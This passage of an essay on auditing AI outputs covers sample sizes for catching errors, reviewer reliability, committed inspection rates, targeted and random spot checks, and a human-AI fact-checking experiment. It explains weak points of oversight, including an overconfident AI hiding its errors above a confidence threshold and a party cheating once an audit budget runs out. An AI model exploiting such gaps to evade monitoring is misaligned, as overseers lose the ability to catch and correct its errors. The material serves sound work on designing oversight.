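| Tell a true error rate of 1% from 2% | about 1,480 checks | about 2,970 checks |
| Find an error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs | 375,000 checks | 750,000 checks |
| Deter a party with g = 1 and F = 9 | 12.5% of outputs | 25% of outputs |
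| Violation rate in the inspection game | 0.625% | 1.25% |

The numbers in the third row are higher than the 1,180 above because reviewers who miss some errors see a lower error rate than the true one. If they catch 80% of errors, true rates of 1% and 2% look like 0.8% and 1.6%, which are harder to tell apart.

Poor reviewers can still measure and deter, with about twice the effort, but they can't catch enough errors. Even if they check every change, 1.2% of changes will still be wrong. Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. Three independent reviewers who each catch 40% of errors would together catch about 78%, so all three would need to check about 96% of the company's changes to catch enough.

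Poor reviewers also give false reassurance. If 375 checks find no errors, the company can rule out an error rate above 1% if reviewers catch 80% of errors (d = 0.8), but only a rate above 2% if they catch 40% (d = 0.4). If it doesn't know d, it can't tell which error rates it has ruled out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the broader point that when nobody knows how reliable the human checkers are, one judgment per output generally can't establish an AI's accuracy. Repeated judgments, expert rulings on disagreements, and seeded errors can help. About 100 seeded errors would be enough to measure a d of 0.8 to within about eight percentage points.

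The method of checking can matter more than the number of checks. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), AI agents added or changed 1,192 numbers in 40 drafts. The researchers drew 300 of these at random before seeing any checker's verdict, so they could not favour numbers already under suspicion. Two AI auditors working from the raw data agreed that 13 of the 300, or about 4%, were wrong. The share could be as high as 7% if every disputed number was also wrong.

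The study also compared ways of catching such errors. A program that recalculated the numbers caught 11 of 13 errors that a human checker had confirmed, while an audit agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model caught two. These rates are imprecise because they rest on so few errors. If they held elsewhere, the program would need about 350 checks to find an error when the error rate is 1%, and the audit agent would need almost 2,000.

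No sample is large enough to reveal errors that the checker can't see. Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and half of those errors are visible only in customers' contracts, which the reviewers never open. For these errors d is zero, so the formula for the number of checks divides by zero. Whether reviewers check a thousand refunds or a million, they will conclude that at most 0.5% are wrong, and a larger sample will make them more confident in that figure. Seeded errors won't expose the problem unless somebody plants one that contradicts a contract. About 600 checks against the contracts would probably reveal the problem.

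### Why audits need a rule or a budget

At an error rate of 0.5%, which is below the company's threshold, a $5 check saves only $4 on average. A manager who judges every check by what it catches will stop all of them, and will then have no checks to show whether the error rate has risen.

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a month and the company audits 375 of them at random. The audit costs $1,875 and saves $1,500 by catching errors, for a net cost of $375. In a normal month, the audit finds one or two errors. If an update raises the error rate to 2%, it finds about six. If the company raises an alarm whenever the audit finds five or more errors, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of normal months and have about a 70% chance of detecting the increase in the first month.

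Noticing the jump is worth far more than $375. At an error rate of 2%, each check saves $11 more than it costs, so checking every change would save the company about $110,000 a month. If audits reveal such a jump one month earlier than customers' complaints would, they pay for themselves as long as jumps happen more than about once every 24 years. At a company with 1,000 changes a month, jumps would have to happen about once every two and a half years for audits to pay for themselves. If customers bear part of the loss, the company gains less from auditing than society does, which is a reason for a regulator to set the minimum.

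So the audit is worthwhile as a whole, even though no single check is worthwhile on its own. This makes the audit easy to cut, especially after a long run of clean results. A written rule or a separate budget protects it from people who judge each check separately.

Inspection theory supports the same conclusion about deterrence. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) compares an inspector who decides anew each time with one who publicly commits to a rate of checks. The committed inspector checks no more often, but the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. Cheating only breaks even at the committed rate and loses money at any higher rate. The commitment has to be binding, because an inspector who sees only good behaviour would otherwise stop inspecting. If the company in the billing example committed to rechecking slightly more than 12.5% of the contractor's work,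 cheating would fall to zero instead of settling at 0.625%.

The same paper shows that when an inspector has used up a fixed number of checks, the other party breaks the rules in every remaining period. If the billing company spends its annual audit budget by October and the contractor knows it, the contractor can approve refunds without reading them for the rest of the year. A fixed rate of checking avoids this problem, and the paper suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections and a public randomising device. The company could likewise have a program select about 4% of each day's changes at random, and not let managers cancel the selection.

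### Where to aim limited checks

Random checks catch errors inefficiently because most of them fall on correct answers. Suppose an AI gives 10,000 answers. It is unsure about 1,000 of them and gets 9% of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 0.25% of those wrong, which makes about 112 errors in all. The company can check only 1,000 answers, with d = 0.8.

| Where the 1,000 checks go | Errors found | Checks on confident answers |
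|---|---|---|
| All on unsure answers | 72 | 0 |
| All at random | 9 | about 900 |
| 400 on unsure answers, 600 on confident ones | 30 | 600 |

Checking only the unsure answers finds eight times as many errors as checking at random. But if an update raised the error rate on confident answers to 2%, the AI would make about 270 errors instead of 112, and a company that checks only unsure answers would still find 72. With the split in the last row, the company would find about ten errors among the confident answers, up from about one before the update.

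The 400–600 split follows a rule that Yin and colleagues use to estimate averages from a limited number of labels. The chance of checking a case should be proportional to the square root of its expected squared error, which for right-or-wrong answers is the square root of the error rate. Unsure answers in the example are wrong 36 times as often as confident ones, so the company should check them six times as often. It must then weight each error it finds by how many similar answers went unchecked, or the AI will look much worse than it is. Split and weighted this way, 1,000 checks measure the overall error rate about as precisely as 2,000 random ones.

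*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports an audit of the reference answers in a database benchmark. The researchers checked all 73 questions that an earlier review had flagged, 40 of the 130 that it had examined without flagging, and 40 of the 305 that it had never had reason to examine. They estimated that between 12.2% and 22.8% of the benchmark's answers were faulty. Three-quarters of the variance in that estimate came from the 305 questions that the earlier review had not examined, and checking 40 more of those would have narrowed the range much more than checking 40 more of the 130.

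*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines targeted and random checks in a method that adjusts itself. The company sets the maximum share of the AI's errors that may escape audit, such as 10%. An auditor checks every output whose confidence score is below a threshold, and spot-checks the others at random, at a rate of perhaps 5%. When the auditor finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly, because the targeted checks are working. When a spot check finds an error, the threshold rises 170 times as far, because at a rate of 5% each error found this way represents about 20 errors among confident outputs.

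The method works even if the confidence scores are bad or the AI changes, though bad scores mean more auditing. It would fail without the spot checks, because an overconfident AI could give all its errors confidence scores above the threshold. The guarantee also weakens when errors are rare, because it depends on the total number of errors. With spot checks at 5% and a moderate adjustment speed (a step size of 0.05), the AI must make about 800 errors before the method is guaranteed to be within five percentage points of the target. At an error rate of 1%, that takes about 80,000 outputs.

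Gibbs and colleagues also assume that an auditor catches every error in the outputs she examines. The method selects those outputs but doesn't ensure that people examine them well. If auditors catch only 80% of the errors in the outputs they examine, 28% of the AI's errors survive instead of 10%. If they catch 50%, more than half survive.

### An experiment on dividing the work

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used a fact-checking experiment to test how to divide cases between people and AI. First, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned more if they were accurate.

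People improved on the AI's accuracy most when it was least certain. When it gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had simply followed it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a probability of 50%.

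The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work and tested them on 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

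The best arrangement gave people only the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69%. Showing them the AI's estimate on those statements changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. For oversight, this means a company could hide the AI's estimate on uncertain cases, lose almost no accuracy, and collect human judgments that the AI had not influenced.

The participants were amateurs. GPT-4o is also now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that got 86.4% of the statements right with web search. The share of statements that the best arrangement leaves to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over letting the AI decide everything would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. Both declines are predictions based on how people behaved with GPT-4o, since the researchers did not rerun the experiment.

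With the newer model, by a rough calculation, about two-thirds of the remaining errors would be in statements that the AI decides alone and nobody sees. People would decide the uncertain 13.9% of statements, and they are right on roughly two-thirds of such cases. Some of the AI's errors may not be real. When the researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent mistakes, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

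The arrangement also depends on knowing how often the AI is right at a given level of confidence. Agarwal and colleagues assume that when the AI gives a probability of 90%, it is right 90% of the time. They point out that a designer can correct an AI's estimates by comparing them with known answers, and repeat this if the material slowly changes. But a company that sends people only the uncertain cases collects no answers for the confident ones, so it can't tell when those estimates need correcting.

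Checking a random sample of the confident cases would fill the gap with modest extra work. Out of 10,000 statements a month, people would decide about 1,390 uncertain ones, and the AI would be wrong on about 10% of the rest, judged by the reference answers. If checkers caught every error, the company could distinguish that error rate from 15% with about 360 random checks, about a quarter of the number of cases people already decide.
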